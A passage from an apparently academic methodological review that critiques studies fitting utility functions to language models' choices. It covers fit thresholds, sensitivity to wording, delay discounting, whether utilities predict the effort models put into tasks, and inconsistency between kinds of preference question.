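The researchers left out any good whose logarithmic curve had a mean squared error above 0.05, and they report that the remaining curves often fit very well. An error of 0.05 corresponds to a typical gap of 0.22 between the curve and a fitted utility. The effect of this gap on an exchange rate depends on the curve's slope. It is equivalent to multiplying the quantity by 1.6 when the slope is 0.5, and by 9 when the slope is 0.1.

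A fixed cut-off therefore treats goods unequally. If a good's utility hardly changes with quantity, the squared error will be small, so the good could pass even if the logarithm explained none of the changes. Its exchange rates would then be almost meaningless. Reporting R² alongside the squared error would reveal such cases, and resampling the choices would give a range for each exchange rate.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the utilities depend on how the questions are asked. They translated the questions into six other languages, changed the wording, punctuation and option labels, and placed the questions after long software-engineering texts. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities were highly correlated across these variations.

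This is good evidence that the overall ranking of outcomes is stable, but weaker evidence that the exchange rates are. The utilities ran from about −3 to 3, so if a change of wording moved one country's curve up or down by 0.35, the correlation over all outcomes would hardly change. But with slopes of 0.5, the same shift would double or halve every exchange rate for that country.

The order of the options, another part of z, also affected the choices. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" in both orders, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Averaging over the two orders turns either habit into an even split, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as indifference. Utilities fitted to the averaged choices predicted held-out choices better, which supports this interpretation. Averaging is reasonable for estimating a preference, but a 50% average does not describe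 what the model does in either order.

### Discounting delayed money

To study delay, the researchers offered the model a choice between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they fitted a logistic curve to the choices and found the delayed sum at which the model would choose each option half the time. Dividing $1,000 by that sum gives the discount factor, the value of a delayed dollar compared with an immediate one.

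They then compared two formulas for the discount factor after n months, each with one parameter k:

- Exponential: D(n) = e^(−kn)
- Hyperbolic: D(n) = 1/(1 + kn)

An exponential discounter reduces the value by the same percentage every month. A hyperbolic one reduces it by a smaller percentage each month as the delay grows. Suppose a model treats $2,000 in a year as equal to $1,000 now. The two formulas then agree at 12 months but not elsewhere:

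| Delay | Equal to $1,000 now, exponential | Equal to $1,000 now, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $1,059 | $1,083 |
| 12 months | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 60 months | $32,000 | $6,000 |

The difference is tiny at one month and very large at five years, so the long delays determine which formula fits better. At long delays, though, even the largest sum offered may be too small to be accepted, as it would be for the exponential model at 60 months in this example. The $32,000 would then have to be extrapolated from the logistic curve.

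The hyperbolic formula fitted GPT-4o's discount factors closely, while the exponential one fitted them poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with general capability and the exponential fit got worse. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the larger models give considerable weight to the future.

The researchers left out models whose answers did not produce a consistent discount curve, so this trend applies only to the rest. Leaving them out is better than reporting meaningless parameters, but the trend should be reported along with the number of excluded models and how capable they were.

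A good hyperbolic fit also doesn't show how a model arrives at its answers. Under the hyperbolic formula, the matching sum is $1,000 × (1 + kn), which is the formula for simple interest. A model that added a fixed amount of interest per month would produce the same curve as one that discounted the future hyperbolically. The immediate sum was always $1,000, so the experiment can't show whether the discount rate depends on the amount.

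### Utilities as incentives

A curve of utilities summarises a model's choices between outcomes. The finding would be stronger if the same utilities predicted what the model does elsewhere. Mazeika and colleagues had some evidence for this, although their test still involved choosing an outcome. When they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

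In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models do better work for outcomes they choose more often. They fitted utilities for seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, over outcomes about religions, countries, animals and policies. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and type of outcome.

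The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. In one version the outcome ranked in the top third by that model's own utilities, and in the other it ranked in the bottom third. Three language models judged the two entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

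Entries written for high-utility outcomes won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. A larger difference in utility did not produce an advantage, and entries written with the promise of saving 1,000 people were no better than entries for a competition with no stated outcome.

The judges could detect differences in quality. Entries written after a direct request to try hard won 76.8% of the time, with a reliable advantage in 25 of the 28 combinations. Entries from a model described as "world-class" instead of "skilled" won 61.2% of the time. Promised outcomes could matter too, since entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no stated cause.

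This is strong evidence that a utility fitted to choices should not be read as a measure of how hard a model will work for an outcome. The utilities may still predict some things beyond the original questions. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which measured preferences matched the models' advice on donations and their pattern of refusals, while the results for task performance were mixed or null. Zhou and Ackerman also did not test the most capable models available, and their interval does not rule out an effect of a few percentage points.

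As with Marks and Vollberg's rating curves, a good fit to one kind of response was a poor guide to another kind.

### Two questions about the same values

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether different questions about the same items give the same values. They gave six language models a description of a person's preferences and asked for numerical judgments about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. In one question, they asked for the most the person would pay for an item. In another, they described two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the person to be indifferent between the two.

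The model's answers to the two kinds of question should be consistent. Suppose the model estimates that the person would pay up to $300 for room A and $380 for room B, and the listed prices are $250 and $300. The person would gain $50 from A and $80 from B, so B could cost $30 more before the two offers were equally good. If the model instead answers that B would have to be $20 cheaper to match A, that answer implies the person prefers A, while the first estimates imply the person prefers B.

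Ford and colleagues gave every item its own value and looked for the values that best matched all the answers, without assuming a formula for how the values depend on an item's features. They required only that each extra dollar of price lower the value of an offer by one dollar. They asked each question 15 times, so that random variation would not look like inconsistency.

Each model was tested on nine groups of questions. Five of the models were inconsistent in all nine groups, and the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, was inconsistent in four. After the best fit, the typical remaining error was 2% to 6% of the average price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. The sets of questions differed, so this doesn't show that hotels are harder in general. In 2% to 13% of comparisons, depending on the model, the answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers.

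These results bear only indirectly on the exchange rates. Ford and colleagues asked models to state amounts of money on behalf of a described person, while Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between two outcomes. A single utility can fit the choices well even if no single set of values fits the numerical answers. But the results show that a good fit to one kind of question doesn't guarantee a good fit to another. If no set of separate values reproduces the answers to both kinds of question, no smooth curve through such values can either.

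A similar check would be easy to run on the exchange rates. If the fitted curves imply that 10 units of one good match 18 of another, and that 1,000 match 5,600, a model offered either choice should pick each option about half the time. One could also ask the model how many units of the second good would match 10 of the first, and compare the answer with 18. For delays, one could replace the immediate $1,000 with $100 and then $10,000 to see whether k stays the same.
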